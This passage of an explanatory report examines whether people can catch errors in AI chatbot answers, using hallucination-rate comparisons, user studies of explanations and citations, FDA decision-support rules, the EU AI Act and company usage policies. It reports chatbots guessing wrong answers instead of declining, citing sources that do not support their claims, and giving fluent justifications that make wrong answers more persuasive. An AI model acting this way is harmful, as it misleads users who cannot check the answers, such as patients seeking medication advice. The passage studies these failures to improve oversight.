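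Confidence in what an answer says may also reveal nothing about what it leaves out. Each statement in the driver's ibuprofen answer could be true for most people, and shading could not mark a missing warning about diuretics. A score for the whole answer could in principle account for omissions, but if the model could recognize that the warning was missing, the developer would do better to have it add the warning. A confidence signal might not have helped the man who ate sodium bromide either, because high confidence would have been justified if ChatGPT's answer was about cleaning.

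### How often leading models guess

An assistant can also signal doubt by declining to answer. This is the easiest signal to understand because it leaves the user with no wrong answer to believe. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models decline to answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

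Its "hallucination rate" is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly:

> Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct, including refusals

A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or otherwise holding back. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong. The firm published these figures in autumn 2026.

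| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and the November figure from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The GPT and Claude models ran at maximum effort. The September figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which also reports a 92% rate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement.

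Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 hard questions correctly, and either answer wrongly or decline on the other 40. The first model, with a rate of 4%, gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times, so about 97% of the answers it gives are right. The second, with a rate of 59%, gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, so only about 72% of the answers it gives are right. A user who can't check the answers is much safer with the first model. The difference is small on easy questions. If both models answered 98 out of 100 correctly, the second would give only about one more wrong answer than the first.

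A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page in September, at 1%. It almost never guessed when it lacked a correct answer, but a model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. The rate also doesn't show how often a model declines a question it would have answered correctly. Such a refusal could be a serious loss for someone with nobody else to ask.

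But a model can decline to answer more often without being weak. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall intelligence index, and credits Argon's score partly to fewer hallucinations. A developer can therefore offer users a capable assistant that seldom guesses, at least on factual questions like these.

Developers may define hallucination rate differently in their own figures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch announcement, then changed the number within hours. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. A difference that large almost certainly means the two tests measured different things, so anyone who uses a hallucination rate to decide where to offer an assistant needs to know which questions were tested and what the rate is a percentage of.

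## Whether explanations and sources help users catch errors

At best, a confidence signal tells users which answers to doubt, but it gives them nothing to check. Chatbots also usually explain their answers, and many link to web pages, which might let users find mistakes themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

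In their main example, an AI says there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws its route, she can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. By contrast, an AI might call a film review positive and highlight some enthusiastic phrases. The phrases are there, but the review may end by calling the film terrible, so she still has to read all of it.

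Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments, covering 29 decision tasks, for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results.

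It can be hard to decide whether an explanation lets people verify an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors and accepted 62.5% of its right answers. Those who also saw an LLM's explanation recovered from 47.5% of its errors and accepted 89.2% of its right answers. These rates imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, while people with explanations were right 72.5% of the time. Fok and Weld had classed written rationales for logical reasoning as not allowing verification. But a logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step. The result therefore arguably fits their theory, though not their classification.

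Even in the maze, an explanation may settle only part of the question. If the route shown crosses a wall, another route may still exist. And if the person wants to know which of three exits is nearest, they need to see the routes to all three. The same is true of much practical advice. A chatbot could accurately quote a line about the ibuprofen dose from the leaflet, and the bus driver still wouldn't know whether another line mattered more.

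### A score for error verifiability

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this idea measurable. They define *error verifiability* as how well the justification given with an answer lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct. The justification is the reasoning the user sees, not any hidden reasoning.

Readers judge each answer twice, once without the justification and once with it. The researchers sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the justification. They then work out how often readers judge correctly *with* the justification in each cell, and average the four results:

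> Balanced score = ¼ × (accuracy on wrong answers missed without the justification + accuracy on wrong answers caught without it + accuracy on right answers rejected without it + accuracy on right answers accepted without it)

A reader who accepts every answer judges all the right ones correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, so her score is ¼ × (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, whether the model is right half the time or 99% of the time. Ordinary accuracy would give her 90% if the model were right 90% of the time, even though she caught no errors. A reader who rejects everything also scores 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1.

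### Why more accurate models can score lower

Zhu and colleagues calculated the score for seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. More accurate models tended to score lower, mostly because they scored lower on wrong answers. The table shows results for three of the models on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
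| Share of the model's answers that were right | 32.9% | 98.0% | 90.3% |
| Reader accuracy on wrong answers missed without the justification | 71.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Reader accuracy on wrong answers caught without it | 90.7% | 17.5% | 81.2% |
| Reader accuracy on right answers rejected without it | 62.2% | 92.1% | 80.3% |
| Reader accuracy on right answers accepted without it | 82.1% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
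| Balanced score | 0.765 | 0.516 | 0.833 |

Qwen3-8B was almost always right, but its readers did little better than someone who accepts every answer. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the trend, since it was accurate and also scored highest of the seven models on this test.

The low scores may not mean that stronger models write more misleading justifications. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder for any reader to spot. There are also few of them, since the researchers sampled 200 questions from each set and a model that gets 98% right makes only about four errors in 200. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare different models' justifications for the same wrong answers.

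Zhu and colleagues also followed two small open models through training. The table shows results for one of them, Tulu 3.1 8B, on grade-school word problems. Each value in the last two columns is the average of two published values.

| Stage of training | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Reader accuracy on wrong answers | Reader accuracy on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 80.0% | 67.5% |
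| After training on example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 79.5% | 91.4% |
| After training on preferred answers | 82.2% | 0.823 | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 74.3% | 93.6% |

The researchers conclude that accuracy rose greatly while the score changed little. Their detailed results are somewhat more favorable to training, because both models finished with higher scores than they started with on all four sets of questions. But most of the improvement came from training on example answers, and the score then rose only slightly or fell. In this case, readers got much better at accepting right answers and slightly worse at catching wrong ones. The researchers suggest that training on preferred answers makes every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes clues that could have revealed the errors.

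### Two methods that made errors easier to catch

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. The researchers tried numbered steps, more formal prose and a shorter version. On the word problems, each of these lowered the scores of all three small models tested, and the shorter version lowered them most. Rewording the least confident answers to sound unsure made little difference.

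A method called *reflect-and-rephrase* did help with mathematics. A model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the justification to point out doubtful steps. This raised the score on the two mathematical sets by between 0.024 and 0.083. The method had no consistent effect on factual questions, probably because comparing several attempts doesn't show which factual claim is true.

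Factual questions needed an outside fact-checker. In *oracle-rephrase*, a model splits the justification into separate claims, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each one. The rewritten justification has a visible note beside any claim that the stronger model judged wrong or could not verify. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086.

Both methods leave the final answer unchanged, even if it is wrong. That makes sense in an experiment on explanations, but a developer with a fact-checker this good would usually do better to correct the answer. Notes are more useful when the checker's verdict is uncertain or the user may have information the checker lacks.

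### The readers were mostly AI models

All the scores above come from three AI readers: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhu and colleagues compared these readers with 19 university students, each of whom judged 16 answers to MATH500 problems. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI readers' agreement with the students was about 0.5, so they are a rough substitute at best. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference could be due to chance, but the justifications didn't help much.

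The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves, unlike most patients reading medical advice. The study did not test the two successful methods on people. The AI readers could reason before judging an answer shown alone but had to judge immediately when it came with a justification, which may explain some of the errors they missed.

Other research suggests that explanations can raise confidence in an answer without helping readers judge whether it is correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who had no way to verify an AI's solutions. Seeing the AI's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave AI readers well-written explanations of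 electricity forecasts. The explanations raised the readers' confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A control experiment suggested that the presence of extra text mattered more than its content.

### Full text, passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three aids that developers already use. They asked 162 US adults to check facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers made 30% of the facts wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an AI's explanation. The rates at which people caught wrong answers and rejected right ones are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

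| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The groups did not differ measurably in overall accuracy, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People who read AI explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers but rejected almost no right ones. People who read passages caught twice as many wrong answers but also rejected about one in six right answers.

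The better aid therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. If these rates stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct decisions than passages whenever the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. At a 5% error rate, passages would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about six and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The difference in harm could easily be that large for a question about a drug dose, but probably not for one about grouse.

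Fok and Weld make a related objection to judging reliance one answer at a time. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for her to follow the AI when she is unsure, even if its answer turns out to be wrong.

The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had actually instructed that AI to justify it, though it still explained why some wrong answers were wrong. An AI asked to argue for and against each answer might mislead fewer people. People also judged lists and summaries more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation. Three paragraphs can easily leave out something that a summary should have included.

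### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately and together. They gave each of 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, along with answers from an assistant that was wrong half the time. All the links led to real, relevant pages.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
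|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit on wrong answers. People rejected few wrong answers in any condition, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

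Some explanations contradicted the answers they supported. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. Simple division was enough to catch the Brazil error, but about 70% of responses to the self-contradicting explanations still agreed with the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could detect contradictions automatically and highlight them.

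### How often people open the sources

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People opened one in about 26% of the cases where they could, and about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a relevant source were right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. In an earlier part of the study, where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%, perhaps because people check more when someone is watching.

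Clicking is much rarer in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, reports on the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and the study counted only the first three sources cited. Still, if people open a source only 1% of the time, links will prevent few errors, even when the cited pages are good.

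Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't necessarily make them check the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students assess answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but clicked on only about 12% of them. Most of their satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references.

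### Whether the sources support the answer

A user who does open the source may find that it doesn't support the chatbot's claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the NOHARM test. For seven LLMs, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even GPT-4o with web search made unsupported statements about 30% of the time. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, citation accuracy for the research tools ranged from 40% to 80%. Some tools also listed many links they never cited in the text, which made their answers look better supported than they were.

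Newer models still have this problem, at least in biomedicine. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but of 4,649 real citations, only 37.4% fully supported the claim. Another 46.7% supported it partly, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. AI models did the grading, and another grader put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%. As with court filings, it is easy to confirm that a source exists, but a patient who opens a medical paper may not be able to tell whether it supports the chatbot's claim fully or only partly.

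Citations still give some indication of accuracy. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), claims that had no support in any retrieved page were less factual than supported claims. A developer could check each claim against its source before showing the answer, then remove or mark any that the source doesn't support. This would help users even if they never clicked a citation.

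### What standard benchmarks leave out

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 11 benchmarks used to study whether models behave as people want, including TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena. Two trained coders from outside the research team rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties. One property was whether the benchmark measures how well a model's output helps a user check, criticize or understand the answer. All 11 scored 0 on this property, as did five more benchmarks the researchers added later.

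Some of these benchmarks have models write out their reasoning, but the researchers gave no credit for that because none of the benchmarks tests whether the reasoning helps a user. The audit covers only 16 benchmarks, most of which had other purposes, so it doesn't rule out other measures of how well a model helps users check its answers. Zhu and colleagues' score is one such measure, and the citation audits measure part of this. But a developer who looks only at the usual scores will learn how often a model is right and almost nothing about whether users can tell when it is wrong.

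The researchers also tested whether telling a model to help users verify its answers would make it do so. They ran three models in four setups, one of which included this instruction. With it, coders' average rating of Claude Opus 4.7 for help with checking rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Each combination of model and setup had only 15 conversations, and the coders rated the replies without testing whether users caught more errors. Even so, a developer can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on its replacement.

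### Testing checkability before launch

A developer who wants to base deployment on users' ability to check answers must therefore measure that ability. The test should use people from the intended audience and real mistakes by the assistant, shown with the same explanations and links as in the finished product. A comparison group should see the answers alone, so that the developer can tell whether the explanations and links help. The balanced score is a useful summary, but the developer also needs separate results for right and wrong answers. A score of 0.75 could mean that users accept 95% of right answers and catch 55% of wrong ones, or that they accept 55% of right answers and catch 95% of wrong ones. The difference matters greatly for advice about medicines, because users would accept 45% of wrong answers in the first case and 5% in the second.

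Such a test needs many wrong answers, because estimating the share of errors users catch to within five percentage points takes about 385 independent judgments of wrong answers. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, getting that many takes more than 19,000 ordinary answers. A developer can save effort by collecting known errors and showing them more often, but because of the prevalence effect, people will probably catch a larger share of them than in real use.

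The developer also has to record how often people open the sources when nobody asks them to check. Suppose users catch 60% of errors after opening a source and 20% otherwise. If they open one for 10% of answers, they catch only 24% of errors overall, compared with 60% in a test that makes everyone open the source.

The best aid depends on the question. If the driver asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen, one quoted line from the leaflet may be enough. If he asks whether he can take it with his other tablets, the assistant should ask what they are and show the leaflet's whole list of medicines to avoid. Even experts can't check for something they have never heard of. In *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), six food science researchers used a tool to inspect an assistant's evidence, but they could not verify information that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.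 Developers have to prevent such omissions in the assistant itself.

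## Rules that separate professional users from the public

US law already contains a version of the proposed rule. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients does not qualify. A company whose software meets the conditions can sell it without going through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before it goes on sale.

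### The four conditions

FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes two nearly identical hypothetical products. Both compare a patient's diagnosis and demographic details with a database of clinical studies and rank the available treatments. The product that ranks chemotherapy drugs for cancer qualifies for the exemption, but the one that ranks treatments for depression does not.

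| Condition | Chemotherapy software | Depression software |
|---|---|---|
| Input: it does not analyze medical images or signals from tests or sensors | Met | Met |
| Information: it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical study | Met | Met |
| Recommendation: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Met | Met |
| Review: it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely mainly on it | Met, because it supplies the full study reports, shows which studies best match the patient, and lists the drugs' warnings | Not met, because it does none of this |

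The input and information conditions limit the data a product can use. Exempt software can use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but software that analyzes the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device.

For the recommendation condition, FDA counts anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care as a professional, including nurses, dentists and pharmacists. Its examples of exempt software include a program that lets a professional enter several drug names and see their known interactions. The pharmacist who spotted the missing diuretic could use such a program without FDA review. The same program made for the bus driver would not be exempt, although the pharmacist already knows most of the interactions it would list.

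Only the review condition depends on how well users can check the recommendations, and it does not require those recommendations to be good. The developer of the depression software could satisfy it by adding the study reports, the best matches and the warnings, without changing the ranking. However, Congress let the US health secretary end the exemption, after notice and a comment period, for software that would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

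### What developers should disclose

FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure to satisfy the review condition. The table's right-hand column gives invented examples of mistakes that each kind of disclosure could help a professional catch.

| What to disclose | A mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | A doctor uses a tool for adults on a child |
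| The information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be | The tool has used a patient's weight from three years ago |
| How the developer built and tested it, including the data and the study results | The developer tested the tool almost entirely on men, and the patient is a woman |
| Relevant details about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | The patient's record has no current list of medicines |

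The FDA wants all this in plain language, with the most useful information first, so that professionals aren't overloaded. A developer can satisfy the condition another way, as long as professionals can still review the basis for each recommendation.

The last row of the table may be the most valuable, because it covers omissions, which sources and explanations rarely reveal. A pharmacist who read that the record contains no list of medicines would know what to ask the driver.

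### Urgent decisions and automation bias

In FDA's view, software for critical, urgent decisions fails the review condition because the professional probably won't have time to do the review. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from smoking, blood pressure and similar facts. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, FDA does intend to regulate it. FDA similarly distinguishes software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain from software that does so for back pain after an injury. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is always a device. The law firm Covington notes that FDA has never defined when a decision becomes urgent.

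Automation bias is part of the reasoning. FDA argues that it grows when people have no time to consider other information.

FDA's only source for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the paper predates widespread use of smartphones. FDA could now cite much better evidence, but it doesn't fit the agency's reasoning neatly. The physicians in Pakistan had more than an hour and still missed errors, and time pressure weakened false confirmation among the pathologists. Enough time is probably necessary for a proper review but doesn't guarantee one.

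### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. The main differences relevant to checking are these:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails it, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
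| Urgent decisions | Fail the recommendation condition | Treated mainly under the review condition |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the recommendation condition | Discussed under the review condition |
| How the software works | Describe its logic or methods | Summarize the general approach, which could include its logic or methods |

The change for single recommendations probably matters most. Under the old guidance, a developer might have had to pad a list with unsuitable treatments to avoid regulation. But a list at least prompts a doctor to compare options. If the software shows only one, she has to think of the alternatives herself and may never notice that it wrongly ruled one out. FDA also doesn't explain how to decide whether only one option is appropriate, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out.

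In January 2025, FDA formally denied a petition challenging the stricter reading in its 2022 guidance, according to National Law Review. A year later, it loosened some of those positions.

The current version of the new guidance, dated January 29, makes a minor correction to the January 6 version. FDA had moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the recommendation condition to the review condition, but the January 6 version kept some of the old wording, which the January 29 version removed from two pages. Many law firms wrote their summaries before the correction. The guidance is not legally binding because it only explains how FDA reads the law, but the four conditions are part of the statute.

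### Patients, caregivers and general chatbots

Software for patients and caregivers can't qualify, because Congress wrote both the recommendation and the review conditions for health professionals. FDA therefore treats software as a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations about their care. One of FDA's examples is software that calculates how much insulin a patient with diabetes should take. It fails the recommendation condition because it is not for a professional, and the review condition because the decision is urgent.

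A license is a crude measure of how well someone can check an answer. A mother who has managed her son's diabetes for ten years may judge an insulin dose better than a dentist can, but only the dentist counts as a health professional. But anyone can verify a license, and no existing test reliably identifies patients who can catch wrong answers.

FDA's policy is not to enforce its device rules against some low-risk software, including some software for patients. According to Covington, FDA's early drafts proposed extending this policy to certain decision support for consumers, but neither the 2022 nor the 2026 guidance did so. The 2026 guidance also leaves out health chatbots and symptom checkers.

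General chatbots are harder to classify because whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. ChatGPT can answer a question about drug interactions, but OpenAI offers it as a general assistant and states that it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside FDA's purview. A government spokesperson told the publication that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none with generative AI, which produces text or images.

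The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), cites a product from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a device with an LLM function. The government's count leaves it out, possibly because the product is, by Innolitics's description, a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

The current position is hard to defend. A company that sold the driver a simple interaction checker could face FDA regulation, but a chatbot can answer the same question, and thousands of harder ones, without FDA review.

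### FDA's proposal to rate risk

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a possible new approach, described in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The approach would rate software on two scales: how far it directs or takes action, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

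*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the FDA considers software for patients potentially riskier than software for professionals, because patients may not know enough to recognize a wrong output. This approach resembles the graduated version of the rule, since the harm rating also depends on severity and the kind of help given. According to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would rank low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would rank high.

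A developer could not lower the rating by adding a disclaimer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. FDA's skepticism is justified because general warnings do little to help people find errors.

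In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees about disclaimers but objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It wants FDA to ask what safeguards exist between an output and a medical decision. A tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

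This is a fair point, but an appointment is a safeguard only if the patient goes to it and mentions what the tool said. As the KFF poll showed, many people who ask AI about their health don't follow up with a doctor.

In the discussion paper, FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards, for example by having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Those clinicians would be checking on patients' behalf and could catch a recurring error that no single patient would recognize, though only after some patients had received it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that FDA has suggested this approach for other devices but has been reluctant to adopt it.

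*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Formal policy could still be months or years away, and the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Whether anyone reviews the basis

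The review condition concerns what software is intended to let professionals do, so a developer can meet it even if no professional ever opens the study reports. FDA comes closest to asking what professionals actually do when it says that some developers may need to do usability testing. But the trials with physicians showed that people who can check answers often don't.

FDA could instead ask developers for the kind of test described earlier, in which professionals use the software and see the disclosed basis beside each recommendation. The trial in Pakistan shows that such a study is feasible with a few dozen physicians, at least for detecting large effects. Requiring one would add cost to products that are currently cheap to launch, so FDA might reasonably limit the requirement to software whose errors could do serious harm.

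An LLM makes the condition harder to meet because even its developer can't fully explain how it reached a particular answer. "We're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. Many medical products also run on another company's model, so the seller may know little about the model's training. FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file this information with it in confidence. That would help FDA's reviewers, but the doctor using the product still wouldn't see the information.

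The basis for a recommendation can mean how the software works in general, or the facts and sources that support the specific advice. A doctor may not need to know how the software works to check its advice. If an assistant warns a pharmacist about ibuprofen, lisinopril and a diuretic and quotes the relevant drug labeling, she can confirm the warning in a minute without knowing what data the model was trained on. Fok and Weld make a similar argument about explanations in general. Information about the whole product is more useful for deciding how far to trust it with a certain kind of patient, and the software's test results would help her more with that than a description of the algorithm.

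LLMs often cite papers that only partly support their claims. Covington notes that FDA has not directly addressed how AI products could meet the conditions, so a developer can't be sure that accurate quotations would be enough.

Provider groups have urged FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but they are probably right about evaluating a product as a whole, since one doctor sees too few cases to learn how often it fails. A doctor is still better placed than the company to notice when a recommendation doesn't suit her patient.

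### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union also relies on people to catch errors, but it puts the duty on a designated overseer. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias.

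The results from the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. The power to override a system helps only when the overseer notices something is wrong.

Article 14 does not yet apply to AI medical devices. The act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as these, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. For high-risk uses outside such products, including some in the courts, the act originally set August 2026, and the Commission proposed December 2027 at the latest.

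### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Companies that make general chatbots have their own rules about professionals. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policies apply to ChatGPT and to products that other companies build with OpenAI's models. Some people thought this wording meant ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but OpenAI said the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

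Read strictly, the policy seems to rule out telling the driver whether he can take ibuprofen with his own tablets unless a pharmacist or doctor is involved, but ChatGPT answers such questions all the time. The rule matters more to a company that wants to sell automated legal or medical advice, because OpenAI can cut off its access.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets two requirements for advice to consumers in high-risk areas, including law and health care. A qualified professional must review the content "prior to dissemination or finalization", and the business must disclose that it used AI. These requirements do not apply to dealings between businesses.

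Under the policy, a clinic that sends patients advice written by Claude needs a clinician to approve it. A patient who asks the Claude app the same question gets an answer without that review, though someone asking alone at home probably needs it more.

### Health products for the public and for clinicians

Both companies now have separate health products for the public and for professionals. ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it is intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI first offered it through a waiting list and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

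In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it sells to hospitals and other health organizations. OpenAI can sign the agreements that US privacy law requires before an outside company handles patients' records. In April, it added ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists once OpenAI has verified their credentials. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare for organizations in January, and also began letting paying US subscribers connect their own health records to Claude.

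OpenAI's verification of clinicians shows that a developer can sort users by license, as the strict version of the rule would require, at low cost. But OpenAI uses the verification to decide who gets a professional tool for free, and the public can still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same medical questions. The two groups mostly get different features, privacy terms and prices.

Separating professionals from the public also affects the help users get with checking answers. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for Healthcare partly on its citations to studies and clinical guidelines, which include titles, journals and dates so that clinicians can check them quickly. Most patients can make less use of a journal citation and would probably get more from a line of the leaflet that comes with their medicine.

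### Telling users to verify

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms make users responsible for checking answers, whether or not they are able to. OpenAI tells users to evaluate answers for accuracy, using human review as appropriate, and not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on Claude's answers without independently confirming that they are accurate.

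These instructions are reasonable for a spreadsheet formula or a restaurant's opening hours. They do little to help the driver, who doesn't know that diuretics matter and so has no reason to look them up. If he searched for the usual dose of ibuprofen and found the chatbot was right, he could sincerely believe he had followed the terms.

Other users know they should ask a professional but can't afford to, and the terms still direct them to one.

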